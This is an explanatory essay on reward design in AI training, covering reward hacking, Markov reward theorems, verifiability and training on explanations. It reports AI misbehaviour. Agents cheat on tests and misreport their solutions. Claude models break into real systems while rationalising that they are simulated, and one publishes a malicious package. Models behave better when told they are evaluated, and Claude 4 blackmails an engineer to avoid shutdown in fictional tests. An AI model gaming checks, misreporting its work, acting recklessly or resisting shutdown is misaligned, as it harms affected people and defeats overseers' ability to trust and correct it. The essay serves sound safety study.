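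The incentive to cheat is greatest on tasks that can't be done honestly. Developers can reduce it by rewarding an accurate report that the task is impossible. In the model from *Fixed or just hidden?*, adding monitors lowers the reward needed for such reports, but monitors help less if they share a blind spot.

Baum's argument is about which behaviour training favours, and a particular run may never produce it. Penalties can also work well in practice, as they seemed to in the Qwen Team's coding runs, but a much more capable model might evade the same monitor.

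### Reasoning that excuses the violation

Baum also argues that training on rewards can change how a model reasons about rules. A rule is normally evidence of what its authors want, but when breaking rules earns reward, training favours treating them as obstacles to get around. It can also favour motivated reasoning, in which the model looks for reasons a rule doesn't apply. This can happen even if the grader never reads the reasoning, because simple reinforcement learning strengthens everything the model wrote on the way to a reward, including a poor excuse.

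Such excuses are common. Thaman found an explicit rationale in the written reasoning of 72 percent of cheating episodes, and many of these rationales described the exploit as legitimate problem-solving. It is less clear that reward caused models to make these excuses.

In September 2026, Anthropic published an alignment assessment of four incidents in which Claude models had broken into real systems during cybersecurity tests. The prompts told the models they had no internet access, but an outside company's test environments had been connected to the internet by mistake. Anthropic at first thought the models attacked real targets because they believed the targets were simulated. After closer study, it concluded that the models' reasoning had been biased towards that belief, and that the models had been reckless in pursuing their tasks.

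The most serious case involved Claude Mythos 5, which published a malicious software package that 15 real systems installed. It kept writing that it was in a simulation. Anthropic tested this claim by restarting the model partway through with edited evidence. When the edits made it clearer that the systems were real, the model acknowledged possible harm more often, but it stopped the attack only when the evidence was unambiguous. Separate copies of the model that saw the same outputs out of context were much more likely to recognise signs of a real system, so the model could read the evidence correctly.

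Anthropic then looked in its training for what caused the biased reasoning and found no single cause. Biased reasoning appeared in reinforcement learning transcripts but did not become more common as training went on, which suggests that the environments were not directly rewarding it. This counts against the simplest application of Baum's argument to these models, but it doesn't exclude a subtler effect, such as a habit learned in earlier training. Adding more alignment training environments reduced the biased reasoning on a separate test.

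In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, compared with about 30 percent for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated, so the 30 percent may not carry over to real systems. Anthropic also found that one of its new monitors, which reads a model's reasoning, would have missed the original incident because the reasoning led it to conclude that nothing real was at risk. The models did not try to hide what they had done or pursue any goal beyond the assigned task.

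### Cheating rates in late 2026

Released models now range from almost no measured cheating to a substantial amount. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems, measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks across 25 scenarios. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, as updated on December 2, 2026, lists these rates for four models from November:

| Model | Developer | Runs in which the agent cheated |
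|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |

All four models faced the same benchmark, so the differences between them are informative, but the absolute rates depend on the scenarios and on small details of the instructions. In *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026), agents were given a test that contradicted the specification. Five of the seven models cheated, in 88 percent of their attempts. When the researchers added a sentence saying which took priority, none of the models cheated in 280 attempts, and in 279 of them the agent left the test failing and reported the conflict. Some cheating is therefore a response to ambiguous instructions, and clearer instructions can prevent it without further training.

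A low cheating rate may also depend on whether the model thinks it is being tested. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a small experiment, which its author calls very tentative, using a task with a planted loophole. When a line was added saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34 to 7 percent, while the rate for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57 to 53 percent.

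The line may have worked as a reminder to behave well, and a single environment can't establish a general pattern. But Golechha and colleagues saw something similar in an Olmo model that cheated. Telling it that it was being evaluated reduced its misaligned behaviour more than telling it to behave well did. If a model recognises a benchmark without being told, its score there may be much better than its behaviour elsewhere.

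Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10 percent of attempts on the author's wider benchmark, about a third of the rate for the next best model, Claude Opus 5.5. It looked so honest that the author at first thought the graders had flagged the remaining cases by mistake, but a closer look showed that the graders were right. The model had described its solutions using different numbers from the ones in its code.

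## Whether reward design is the hardest part of training

Much of this misbehaviour began with a grader that rewarded the wrong thing, which is one reason to call reward design the hardest part of training. "Hardest" could mean that it takes the most labour, that researchers understand it least, or that mistakes in it do the most damage. A task can be hard in one of these senses but not the others. Labelling a million images takes a great deal of labour but is well understood, while a badly chosen weight in a reward function can do great damage even though it takes only a second to type.

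### Tasks that no reward can express

One argument that reward design is the hardest part of training is that some tasks have no correct reward of the usual kind, so even a perfect designer would fail. The usual kind, called a Markov reward, depends only on the agent's current situation and action, not on what it did earlier. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) treats a task as a set of acceptable policies and proves that, for some tasks, no Markov reward gives all of those policies a higher return than every other policy.

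In a simplified version of one of their examples, an agent passes through two rooms and turns left or right in each. The designer wants exactly one left turn and one right turn, in either order. Let L₁ and R₁ be the rewards for turning left and right in the first room, and L₂ and R₂ the rewards in the second.

| Turns | Return | Acceptable? |
|---|---|---|
| Left, right | L₁ + R₂ | Yes |
| Right, left | R₁ + L₂ | Yes |
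| Left, left | L₁ + L₂ | No |
| Right, right | R₁ + R₂ | No |

The returns of the two acceptable policies add up to L₁ + R₁ + L₂ + R₂, and so do the returns of the two unacceptable ones. No choice of the four numbers can make both acceptable policies score higher than both unacceptable ones, because the acceptable pair would then have a larger total.

Such tasks appeared in nearly every setting that Abel and colleagues tried. They drew random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, most with four states and three actions, and found that Markov rewards could express only some of the sets. The share that could be expressed fell as the acceptable policies became more different from one another.

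A standard linear program can efficiently construct a reward when one exists. A policy's return is the sum of its visit counts weighted by the rewards, so requiring one policy to beat another gives a linear inequality in the rewards. The program finds rewards that satisfy all the inequalities or shows that none exist.

In one test, the agent moved around a grid where it sometimes slipped sideways, and the designer wanted it to be extremely cautious near a fire. The usual reward, +1 for the goal and −1 for the fire, encouraged slightly different behaviour, but the constructed reward produced that caution.

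The designer has to say in advance which policies are acceptable. With three actions, there are only 81 policies that never choose at random if there are four states, but about 3.5 billion if there are 20. The designer also has to know the environment, because a task may have a suitable reward in each of two environments but no single reward that works in both.

A Markov reward can't make a random policy the only optimal one. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) shows that if playing rock, paper and scissors with equal probability is optimal, then always playing rock is optimal too. Adding the KL penalty used for language models removes this limitation. If all three moves earn the same reward and the reference policy plays each a third of the time, then playing them with equal probability is the only optimal policy under the penalised objective.

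### Five conditions for a reward

Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out exactly when a Markov reward is enough. The hypothesis in their title, from the computer scientist Richard Sutton, is that all goals amount to maximising the expected total of some reward. They describe a goal as a person's preferences between gambles, where each gamble leads to various histories, or records of what happened, with various probabilities. A Markov reward can express these preferences, with a discount that may vary from step to step, if and only if they meet five conditions:

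- *Completeness:* the person can compare any two gambles, even if only to call them equally good.
- *Transitivity:* someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.
- *Independence:* mixing both gambles with the same chance of a third outcome doesn't change which one the person prefers.
- *Continuity:* if B lies between A and C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.
- *Temporal γ-indifference:* adding the same experience to the start of two histories multiplies the strength of the preference between them by a factor from 0 to 1, which depends only on that experience.

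The two-room task violates the last condition. The designer prefers the second turn to be the opposite of the first, so changing the first turn reverses the designer's preference in the second room. Multiplying a preference by a number from 0 to 1 can weaken it but can't reverse it.

This failure is easy to fix by giving the agent a memory. If the state in the second room includes the first turn, the designer can reward a second turn that differs from the first. In general, the first four conditions guarantee a reward that depends on the whole history. A language model's grader can usually read the entire prompt and response, so the fifth condition is seldom an obstacle.

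Memory doesn't help with the other conditions. Suppose a taxi company wants to earn as much as it can while averaging no more than one accident a year.

| Plan | Average income, millions | Average accidents | Allowed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drive cautiously | 1 | 1 | Yes |
| Drive fast | 3 | 2 | No |
| Toss a coin: drive cautiously or stay parked | 0.5 | 0.5 | Yes |
| Toss a coin: drive fast or stay parked | 1.5 | 1 | Yes |

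The company prefers driving cautiously to driving fast, but it prefers the last gamble to the one above it. These preferences violate the independence axiom, so no single reward can produce both rankings. The designer would have to enforce the accident limit separately or settle for a penalty per accident.

Completeness and continuity also exclude some goals that people seem to have. Bowling and colleagues mention justice and mercy as values that may not be comparable. A person violates continuity if they would not accept any chance of a death, however small, for a little more convenience. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) warns that anyone who writes a goal as a reward rules out values like these, often without noticing.

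Using several rewards at once helps, because a reward with several dimensions can pick out any set of non-random policies, apart from degenerate cases, as Miura (2023) proves in *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward*. In the two-room task, one reward could count left turns and another right turns, and the designer could accept only policies that score 1 on both. But the goal would no longer meet all five conditions, and the developers would need a training method that can handle more than one reward.

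These theorems explain few of the failures seen in practice. A reward for finishing the CoastRunners course quickly would have been easy to express, and so would a realistic crash penalty for a car. The designers didn't use them because they hadn't foreseen what the rewards they wrote would favour.

### Trainable because checkable

A more practical argument comes from the AI researcher Jason Wei, whose essay *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (2025) proposes that the ease of training AI to do a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. He lists five properties that make a task trainable:

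- Everyone agrees on what a good solution is.
- A check takes only seconds.
- Many checks can run at the same time.
- The result of the check closely tracks the quality of the solution.
- It is easy to rank solutions, and not only to pass or fail them.

A sudoku is quicker to check than to solve, but an essay can take longer to fact-check than to write, and a new diet takes a moment to propose and years to test. Developers can make solutions easier to check by preparing in advance, for instance by writing an answer key or a thorough set of tests. Wei treats the ability to check solutions as equivalent to the ability to build a reinforcement learning environment. If he is right, developers can't use reinforcement learning to train for a task without a good grader.

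Wei's main evidence is that nearly all popular AI benchmarks are easy to check and that AI has solved most of them. This evidence is weaker than it sounds because, as Wei says, a benchmark that was hard to check would be unlikely to become popular, so progress on such tasks would rarely be recorded. He also doesn't measure verifiability, so "proportional" is a figure of speech.

Most of the difficulty is in designing a check that tracks quality. Wei observes that any layperson can quickly tell whether a website like Instagram works. But a layperson can't tell whether it stores passwords safely, so a model trained on laypeople's verdicts would get no reward for building a site that does.

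By the same argument, reward design is not always the hardest part of training. One of Wei's examples is finding the smallest hexagon that holds 11 smaller ones, a kind of problem that Google's AlphaEvolve system tackles by making guesses and checking them. Writing the reward for this problem is almost trivial, and nearly all the difficulty is in finding a better arrangement.

### Where laboratories put their effort

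Recent statements from laboratories don't single out rewards as what takes the most effort. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic changed the safety training of its Claude models after the Claude 4 family. It lists improvements to training data, reinforcement learning environments and rewards alongside new methods. It also reports that laboratories are rapidly expanding the number and variety of their environments. An environment includes a task and often some tools as well as a grader, so only part of the effort spent on environments goes into rewards.

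Kutasov and colleagues call trying many versions of the training data one of the most important parts of their project. Another Anthropic team, which studies models' internal workings, is putting more effort into finding out what training has already done. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that the team has shifted over the past year towards research likely to help with safety immediately or within 18 months, and has recently invested heavily in investigating why models misbehaved.

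Neither account gives hours or dollars, so they can't show which part of training takes the most labour. They suggest that reward design is one large job among several. The work is also ongoing, since designers keep revising rewards by trial and error, and the Qwen Team had to keep repairing its graders as its models improved.

### The damage a wrong reward can do

The claim that reward design is the hardest part of training is stronger if "hardest" means most damaging when done wrong. Even so, Marklund and colleagues acknowledge that most known examples of reward hacking are benign and that designers can usually fix the objective. They worry about much more capable agents.

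One example is an agent that maintains the software for a power grid and is rewarded based on the number of outages and on periodic simulation tests. A superintelligent agent would be skilled enough to get harmful changes accepted if they happened to increase its reward.

One argument that no designer could practically supply enough information for a safe objective is based on counting bits. If everything the designer tells the agent about the goal fits in k bits, the proxy reward can contain at most k bits of information about the true reward. This limit applies whether the designer writes code or compares outputs.

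This argument doesn't apply to objectives that judge actions directly, such as imitating what people do. But developers can't train a model to find a cure for cancer by imitating people, because nobody knows how to find one. The most valuable uses of AI are therefore also the ones that rely on outcome-based rewards.

Mistakes outside reward design can also do serious harm. When Claude models broke into real systems during cybersecurity tests, the immediate fault was an internet connection that should not have been there.

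### What a correct reward leaves unsolved

Several hard problems would remain even with a perfect reward. The CoinRun agent had a correct reward but still learned to run past the coin, and training on more varied levels fixed the problem.

Exploration is another problem. A pass-or-fail reward gives at most one bit of information per attempt, and less when one result is much more likely than the other. If an attempt succeeds with probability p, the average information is

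−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

When the reward depends only on whether an answer is correct, each attempt provides an average of 1 bit of feedback if the model succeeds half the time, 0.08 bits if it succeeds once in 100 attempts, and 0.01 bits if it succeeds once in 1,000. Attempts can also be long. *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* reports that the first version of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 used about 12,000 tokens on each problem from AIME, a mathematics competition, and that the May 2025 version used about 23,000. At that length, a model that solves half its problems gets one bit of feedback for about every 23,000 tokens it writes. When a model learns to predict text, by contrast, every token provides feedback.

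Making the grader more accurate doesn't help if every attempt fails, because even a flawless test suite gives the model nothing to learn from. Grading individual steps would give more feedback, but someone has to decide what makes a step good, so part of the exploration problem becomes a reward design problem.

### Teaching a model the reasons

The most interesting evidence against the claim is that explaining good behaviour to a model can greatly change how it acts. In fictional scenarios from 2025, Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. Kutasov and colleagues considered whether a faulty reward had encouraged this and concluded that the main cause was a gap in the safety training, which had consisted almost entirely of ordinary chats in which the model had no tools. When the model could act, it drew on what it had learned from its pretraining text, probably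 including science fiction about badly behaved AIs.

They then trained Claude Sonnet 4 on different kinds of examples and measured how often it misbehaved in three tests, where it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime.

| Extra training | Amount of text, tokens | Misbehaved |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| An AI resists similar temptations | 30 million | 15% |
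| The same, with the AI discussing its ethical reasons | About 30 million | About 3% |
| More examples with reasons | About 85 million | About 1% |
| An AI advises people who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million | About 1% |

The advice examples were the least like the tests, since a person faced the dilemma and the AI only talked about it. Training on them still worked as well as training on 28 times as much text that closely resembled the tests, and the model trained on them also did better on a separate, automated audit of its behaviour.

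The quality of the examples mattered a lot. Claude drafted each response and then rewrote it to fit the relevant part of its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why. When the researchers skipped the rewriting, the misbehaviour rate was 19 percent, only slightly lower than with no extra training.

In other experiments, Anthropic trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories about AIs behaving admirably. A large, well-made set of these texts reduced the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 percent, even though the stories weren't about blackmail. The benefits lasted through later reinforcement learning. Anthropic also reports, in a summary of *Model Spec Midtraining* (2026), that teaching a model the content of such a specification improves how it generalises from later alignment training.

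A likely reason is that a pretrained model has already learned what blackmail is and why people object to it. Training on explanations can draw on that knowledge, whereas training on rewards depends on what the model happens to produce. But Kutasov and colleagues don't claim to fully understand why their methods work, and their experiments don't show that explanations can do something rewards can't, because the table only compares sets of examples with each other. The researchers also report similar results from using the same prompts in reinforcement learning with suitable rewards.

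OpenAI has evidence that rewards can also teach broad good behaviour. In a study described in *Beneficial Trait RL* (Samyani and Jozdien, 2026), the company rewarded traits such as truthfulness in realistic scenarios and saw improvements on several other alignment tests. Samyani and Jozdien reproduced the main results on OpenAI's smaller open model, gpt-oss-20b, with only 100 training steps. The results were much weaker on other models, which they attribute partly to the quality of their training data.

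Even with explanation, Anthropic still had to specify what it wanted. Somebody had to write the constitution, and a model had to judge whether each response fitted it. When the researchers instead selected examples using the reward model from their human-feedback training, the results were worse than with a simple judge. They believe the reward model was a poor measure of how an AI should behave in these situations. Kutasov and colleagues also warn that their methods are no substitute for good reinforcement learning, and they don't expect these methods to stop a model from learning to cheat in environments that encourage it.

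### Training that changes only what it touches

Researchers may understand generalisation even less well than reward design. In December 2026, Lindsey wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. *Teaching Claude Why* had come from the same company seven months earlier.

The two accounts are compatible. Kutasov and colleagues had found the same weakness in training on situations like the test. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had that training, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but in unfamiliar situations it misbehaved far more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5. Their better methods worked in a wider range of situations, but they could check this only on the tests they had. They also found that models gave different answers about "what Claude thinks" and "what you think", so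 the models had not fully adopted what they were taught about Claude's character.

Narrow training also makes evaluation harder, because it reduces misbehaviour on the test more than it reduces misbehaviour elsewhere. The developer then loses a warning sign while most of the problem remains. Lindsey adds that newer models do more of their thinking without writing it down, so developers can learn less about what training taught them by reading their reasoning.

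In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger thought most existing models were "pretty well aligned" despite some issues, but he remained very worried about future ones. If he was right about the models of 2025, developers were getting acceptable behaviour most of the time despite imperfect rewards.

### Tasks where the claim holds

The claim holds best for capable agents that take many steps towards a result that is slow or expensive to check, such as agents that drive, recommend content or run a power grid. The designer has to trade several goals against one another, the agent can find strategies the designer never considered, and a mistake may not show until it has done harm. Better data and exploration would help such an agent, but would also help it find the flaws in its reward.

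The claim that reward design is the hardest part of training is weak for problems with a quick and complete check, such as packing hexagons, because finding a good solution is much harder than scoring one. It is also weak for the pneumonia classifier, where images from more hospitals would have helped more than a different loss. The claim is doubtful for a chatbot's character, because people can describe the character they want in plain language and a pretrained model can understand the description, but nobody can yet reliably predict how far the training will generalize.

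Coding is harder to classify. It looks like hexagon packing when a test suite grades the work. But once a model can find the original solution online or edit the tests, the designer has to decide which ways of passing count, and coding becomes much more like driving.
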